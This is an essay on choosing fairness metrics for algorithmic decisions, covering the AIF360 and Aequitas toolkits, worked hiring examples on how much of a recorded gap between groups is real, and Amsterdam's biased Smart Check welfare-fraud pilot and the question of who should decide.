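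The AIF360 toolkit contains 77 metrics. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Understanding and Measuring Bias with AIF 360*, Mahoney and colleagues recommend using several, chosen with the help of experts and "key stakeholders within your organization". This leaves out people outside the organization, such as job applicants and welfare claimants. They do call the toolkit only a starting point for a broader discussion.

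Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, also start from the lack of consensus about metrics. Their toolkit, from the University of Chicago, includes a "fairness tree", a series of questions that lead the user to a metric. According to *What is the Fairness Tree?*, users, who may include people the program will affect, should answer from their own perspective. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore has adapted the tree. Users of this version first say whether fairness in their case is about equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions, and then whom they are most concerned about, such as qualified people who miss an opportunity or unqualified people who get one.

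These questions are about harms, so people who disagree about causes can give the same answers. Someone who blames bad schools and someone who blames a lack of effort may both worry most about turning away qualified applicants. But a user who chooses "wrong predictions" needs a reliable record of who was qualified. If the test wrongly marked 20 qualified people in Group B as unqualified, the software will count their rejections as correct.

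Two officials who answer from their own perspectives may also end up with different metrics, and the tree gives them no way to choose between the two. DSSG's *Welcome to Aequitas* describes audits of both representation and errors, and running both would at least make the disagreement visible. The imperfect predictor in the hiring example would pass the error audit but fail the representation audit.

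### The cost of a wrong α

Both toolkits offer distinct options, but the truth about the records may lie between them. Hertweck and colleagues mention work that interpolates between the two worldviews, and Yeom and Tschantz do so with α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. An official will probably set α incorrectly, so the consequences of an error are worth calculating.

Suppose half of the 60/40 gap is real, so 55 people in Group A and 45 in Group B are qualified. Suppose also that the employer ranks people correctly within each group, so its only mistakes come from how many it selects from each. If it selects 50 from each group, five qualified members of Group A are rejected and five unqualified members of Group B are hired. If it follows the records and selects 60 from Group A and 40 from Group B, five unqualified members of Group A are hired and five qualified members of Group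 B are rejected. Either way, the employer makes ten mistakes about 200 people, so both rules are 95% accurate.

The table gives the number of mistakes for three possible truths.

| How the employer selects | 60 and 40 qualified (α = 1) | 55 and 45 qualified (α = 0.5) | 50 and 50 qualified (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records: 60 and 40 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Corrects half the gap: 55 and 45 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
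| Demographic parity: 50 and 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Yeom and Tschantz's Theorem 8 covers the case in which an official sets the value too low. If the true value is α and the official enforces α′, construct accuracy can be at most

1 − ½ × (α − α′) × recorded gap

With demographic parity, α′ is 0, so the limit is 1 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.95, as in the table.

When the cap is too high, Theorem 9 shows only that a program can pass the α-disparity test and still amplify the disparity. It gives no figure for accuracy, because the test limits the gap without requiring one. An employer who is allowed a gap of 20 points can still select 55 and 45 and make no mistakes. The test therefore forces mistakes only when the cap is too low.

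But an employer who copies the records uses the whole 20 points and makes as many mistakes as under parity. Yeom and Tschantz would say that parity reduces accuracy here and that copying the records amplifies a disparity. Someone who dislikes parity could fairly ask why the five people from Group A who lost out count only as a loss of accuracy.

An official who knows nothing about α has some reason to correct half the gap, because that rule never makes more than ten mistakes, while the other two can make 20. The reason is weaker if the official thinks the records are equally likely to be completely right or completely wrong, because all three rules then make ten mistakes on average.

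The official may also think some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose every value of α seems equally likely, and turning away a qualified member of Group B seems twice as bad as turning away a qualified member of Group A, perhaps because Group B has already suffered discrimination. The best setting is then one third. The true value has a two-thirds chance of being higher, which hurts Group A, and a one-third chance of being lower, which hurts Group B and which the official counts as twice as bad per person, so the two risks balance. The employer would select about 53 people from Group A and 47 from Group B. An official with the opposite weights would choose two thirds, or about 57 and 43. Although the two officials have strongly opposed values, their choices differ by only three or four places in each group, compared with ten between parity and the records.

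All these figures depend on the correct ranking. Suppose instead that the employer has only a yes-or-no record, which wrongly lists five people in Group A as qualified and misses five qualified people in Group B. To reach parity, the employer must randomly drop ten of the 60 recorded as qualified in Group A and randomly add ten of the 60 recorded as unqualified in Group B. On average, fewer than one of the ten additions is qualified. The employer makes about 27 mistakes this way, compared with ten from copying the flawed record. Even selecting the right number from each group, 55 and 45, leads to about 18 mistakes. Knowing α is therefore of little use to an employer who can't tell which members of Group B the test underrated.

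### Measures both sides can accept

A better test would help whatever α is. Yeom and Tschantz recommend an investigation after a failed fairness test, which may reveal that the records misrepresent the construct or that the program needs better features. In their example, a university counts students as successful if they graduate within six years. If members of some groups often take longer for socioeconomic reasons but do well in the end, the university could allow eight years instead. People can agree that the six-year measure missed some successes, whether they attribute the delay to students' lack of effort or lack of money.

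Better measurement takes time and money, and waiting eight years yields evidence about students who applied long ago. The new test may also show the same gap or a wider one, and people who expected it to vindicate Group B may then distrust it too. Keydana points out that if all the available information is biased, discrimination becomes very hard to prove. Better measurement also cannot settle what an employer owes to people whose schools left them less qualified.

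Officials can also require developers to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps, which US law already encourages in some cases. The imperfect predictor is right about 80 people in each group. Compare it with another model that is right equally often:

| | First model, Group A | First model, Group B | Second model, Group A | Second model, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 | 47 | 33 |
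| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 12 | 7 | 13 |
| All selected | 56 | 44 | 54 | 46 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The second model reduces the gap from 12 points to eight without any loss of accuracy. Someone who trusts the records gives up little by accepting it, and someone who distrusts them gets a smaller gap.

But the second model no longer meets equalized odds, since it selects 78% of the qualified people in Group A and 83% of those in Group B. A qualified applicant from Group A whom only the first model would have selected can object that the developer chose the second for its effect on groups. People on the other side can object that the models were judged equally accurate using the disputed record. A search limited to such models may exclude the one that best identifies people whom the test underrated.

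People support help before the decision, such as training, for different reasons. Someone with an external explanation can see it as making up for bad schools, while someone with an internal explanation can see it as a chance to earn the job. Much of Lam's worry about dependence also doesn't apply, because training improves qualifications without changing the decision rule.

This year's applicants may not be able to wait for training, and its effect on the gap depends heavily on who takes part. Suppose the employer offers it to all 40 unqualified people in Group A and all 60 in Group B. If a quarter of each group's trainees become qualified, the number of qualified people rises to 70 in Group A and 55 in Group B, and the gap falls from 20 points to 15. If half of Group A's trainees succeed but only a quarter of Group B's, the numbers are 80 and 55, and the gap grows to 25. Reserving the places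 for Group B would keep the gap from growing, but many supporters of equal treatment would object.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had to make such choices for Smart Check, a program it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look for mistakes or fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the program. Investigators can demand applicants' bank records and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

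The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. This was fairness through unawareness, and it did not prevent a gap. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
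|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The top row compares the groups on demographic parity, the next on predictive parity, and the bottom row gives the false positive rate, which is part of equalized odds. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by predictive parity, because flags on them were more often mistakes, but it was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures.

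The city chose the measure in the third row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the harm of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the predictive measure, which it considered too narrowly focused on efficiency. So officials chose a criterion without first deciding why non-Dutch applicants' files more often seemed to need investigation.

They couldn't avoid the question of causes altogether, because the false positive share depends on base rates:

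false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing to investigate

The figures imply that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether the recorded difference between the groups is real, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

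To reduce the gap, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This brought the groups' base rates in the training data closer together, so the city in effect treated part of the recorded gap as not real. That resembles choosing an α below 1, but without a public argument about what α should be.

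On test data, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap in the predictive measure grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and others. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole did not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, for instance.

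In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying those who deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. The excess of flags is easier to explain, since over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

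Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot that November. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that returning to a biased human process is also a decision.

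The Amsterdam case shows that a fairness criterion is a limited safeguard. The city defined fairness, tested for it and corrected the model, but the result didn't last when new applicants arrived. One failed pilot does not prove that every such program will fail, and testing let the city stop early. Some of the money might have done more good if spent before the decision point. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalls that a colleague suggested hiring people to contact residents personally. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

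### Who has the authority to choose

Amsterdam consulted many people, but few of them had any power to decide. In 2021 officials first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The group's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No choice of fairness metric could have resolved that objection.

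The city went ahead anyway. Elected councillors learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had set for the start of the pilot, and IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked. The city said in the national algorithm register on Overheid.nl that it would determine after the pilot whether the method was "better for Amsterdam citizens". In a letter that October, the city government acknowledged the risk of bias but called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

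One view is that officials should adopt whatever criterion most people consider fair. Voters have to live under the rule, and Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic fairness, says algorithmic systems "only work when people buy into them". If officials followed the available surveys, they would usually avoid openly favoring one group.

However, the majority may not be the people harmed by the program's mistakes. Most people in Amsterdam don't receive welfare, so a citywide vote could approve a program that nearly every claimant opposes. Giving claimants a veto is also a problem, because taxpayers and honest applicants have an interest in catching fraud too. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would have approved the program. He may be right, but a consultation gives officials little democratic authority if a "no" changes nothing.

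Yeom and Tschantz would set α through research and public dialogue, which suit different parts of the problem. Research can help estimate how many qualified people a test missed, which a vote can't do. The public is better placed to say how bad it is to turn away a qualified member of each group, or whether a gap that comes from bad schools should count as real in hiring. Hertweck and colleagues expect that choosing a metric may require discussion with stakeholders and a compromise, since people will rarely all agree.

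The question officials ask the public also matters. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* describes a tension between fairness constraints and people's welfare, and a question about abstract criteria would hide that tension. People could give a more informed answer if they saw how many qualified applicants from each group a rule would turn away.

If the criterion reflects a political view, a newly elected government seems entitled to change it, as it may change taxes. But the applicant ranked 55th in Group A, with the same record, would then get a job under a government that follows the records and not under one that requires parity. Changing the rule often, say every four years, would also make it hard to learn which rule works, and the country might never find out whether Lam's long-term predictions are right.

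A legislature could instead fix the procedure and let the number vary. It could require the employer to publish its estimate of α with the evidence for it, and to revise the estimate when a new study of the test appears. A new government could still change the weight it gives to each kind of mistake, but it would have to say so openly. Politics would still affect the choice, because someone has to appoint the people who judge the studies.

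Lam hopes to help policymakers on both sides design rules "aligned to their political agendas" and to society's shared democratic values. Offering unawareness to the right and affirmative action to the left looks neutral and avoids telling either side its values are wrong. It may also help opponents understand each other's reasoning.

But the offer is biased in less obvious ways. If half the gap is real, each party gets a rule that makes ten mistakes and has little reason to look for the one that makes none. Someone who blames bad schools but wants every applicant judged by the same standard doesn't fit either package. Lam's table omits equalized odds and predictive parity. His descriptions aren't neutral either. He assumes that everyone has free will, and suggests that believing in internal control over one's life may be related to a "growth mindset" and believing in external control to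 a "victimhood mindset". Few people who attribute inequality to discrimination would accept that description of their view.

Matching rules to agendas also leaves the choice between packages to the party in power. The people who apply for the job or the benefit don't get to choose, though shared democratic values presumably include giving them some say. IJmker thinks Amsterdam's careful protocols obscured questions that its politicians had never settled and that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as what kinds of profiling are justified.
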